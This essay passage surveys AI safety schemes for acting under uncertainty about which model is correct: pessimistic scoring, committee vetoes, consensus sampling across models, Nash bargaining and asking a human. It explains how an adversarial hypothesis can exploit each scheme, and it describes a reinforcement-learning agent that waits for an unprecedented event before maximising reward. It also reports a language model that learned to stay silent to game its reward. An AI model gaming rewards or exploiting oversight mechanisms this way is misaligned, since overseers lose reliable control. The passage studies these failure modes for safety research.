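Pessimism can backfire if an adversary chooses some of the scores. Suppose the typist scores action a at 0.9 and action b at 0.1, while the adversary's copy scores them at 0 and 1. The worst-case score is 0 for a and 0.1 for b, so a pessimistic AI picks b even if the typist has almost all the weight. The adversary only has to score every action at zero except the one it wants. Pessimism protects the typist only if the AI has a safe alternative whose score the adversary can't lower, such as waiting for a person to answer.

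Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use hypotheses to veto actions but not to choose them. They imagine a committee whose members have equally credible theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could ignore a warning from the member with the correct theory. That warning always counts if the committee rejects any action that its most worried member considers too dangerous.

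This was tested in a game where an agent chooses among ten actions and an unusually high reward causes an explosion. With a low threshold for taking a theory seriously, there were few explosions, but the system rejected almost every action. When the threshold was high, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. A veto also lets an adversary whose program is credible stop the AI from doing anything useful by calling every action harmful, though the adversary can't get its own action chosen.

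### Agreement among a few models

Requiring agreement may be useful even when the correct model has most of the weight. Developers often train language models to earn rewards while penalising them for departing from a model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the imitator is a mixture weighted by program length. The mixture includes models in which the human starts maximising the reward after some simple event that has never happened. No evidence counts against those models yet, so an agent can wait for the event and then start maximising the reward itself for only a small penalty. More human data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

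In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned rewards for positive replies from a simulated student. The model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply counted as neutral and staying silent added little penalty once the silence had begun. The agreement-based imitator would avoid the theoretical problem, but nobody has found a practical way to compute it.

A simpler version uses a small number of separately developed models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all the probabilities they give it. If the algorithm accepts nothing in R attempts, it returns no answer.

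Suppose two safe models give a harmful output a probability of 0.001 and a hostile model gives it 0.9. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts that output about 0.3% of the time when it comes up, so the chance of producing it in one attempt is 0.001. Over R attempts, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. One safe model is enough for this guarantee, but if only one is safe, the hostile models can make the algorithm refuse every time. Even when all the language models are harmless, they may overlap too little for the algorithm to accept long answers.

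*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a variant that tosses a coin when there is no agreement and sometimes returns one of the rejected outputs that came closest. This makes the system more useful for everyday requests, but it would be a poor way to make an irreversible decision.

Some of the same researchers now think the danger from imitation is small. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including Christiano's from 2016.

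### Giving a minority its share

Asking a person reveals which hypothesis is wrong. Bargaining instead leaves the disagreement in place and gives each hypothesis some influence over the outcome.

The simplest rule is a lottery in which the AI draws one program, with probability equal to its weight, and takes the action that program scores highest. An adversary gains nothing by lying about its scores, because the scores don't affect the draw. But a typist with 1% of the weight has a 99% chance of getting nothing.

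The AI could divide the future's resources in proportion to each observer's share. Some people might be nearly as happy with 1% of the reachable universe as with all of it. But if the typist were 133 bits behind, their share would be about 10^-40. That fraction of the ordinary matter in the observable universe has roughly the mass of an asteroid a few kilometres across.

Compromise could do better. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose the typist and the adversary both score a third action, c, at 0.8, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The products are 0 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.64 for c, so Nash's rule selects c. Maximising a weighted average would select b if the adversary had 99% of the weight.

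But nobody can check an adversary's scores. If its program scores c at 0, b wins because it is the only action with a product above zero. This works like a threat to reject every agreement except the one the adversary wants. The designers must also decide how much each program counts. If all programs count equally, the adversary can create more of them by adding filler bits. If programs count by weight, each score is raised to the power of its program's share, and an adversary with 99% of the weight gets b without lying. A bargaining rule therefore has to resist both threats and duplication, and Leake's hope for Rose covers only threats.

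### When nobody can answer

Asking works only if a real person receives the question and the AI observes the answer, which then eliminates every program that predicted a different one. A one-shot scheme such as QACI has no such step after the AI starts. Putting a question inside the sum wouldn't help, because each program would supply its own answer, and the adversary's program would return whatever the adversary wants.

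The person also has to remain available for as long as the AI can make irreversible decisions. If the adversaries know when the questions will stop, they can wait until then. In a scheme that fixes its goal before launch, the questions stop before the AI makes any decisions.

A person can report what they think now, but not what they would conclude after a thousand years of reflection, which is often the information a value-learning scheme needs. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident may still fail to recognise one in someone else's plan. Asking the mentor to act may therefore be safer than asking them to approve a plan, though an AI that only imitates its mentor may achieve little that the mentor couldn't.

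A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a partial substitute for asking. The AI could infer a person's goals mainly from periods for which the credible hypotheses agree about what the person will do. It might then learn the person's instrumental goals, such as staying safe or acquiring useful knowledge, without settling what the person ultimately wants. One reply calls this a decent approach if people are satisfied with such limited goals and use the AI as a step towards a better one. The approach wouldn't supply a permanent goal, because the hypotheses disagree most about the distant future.
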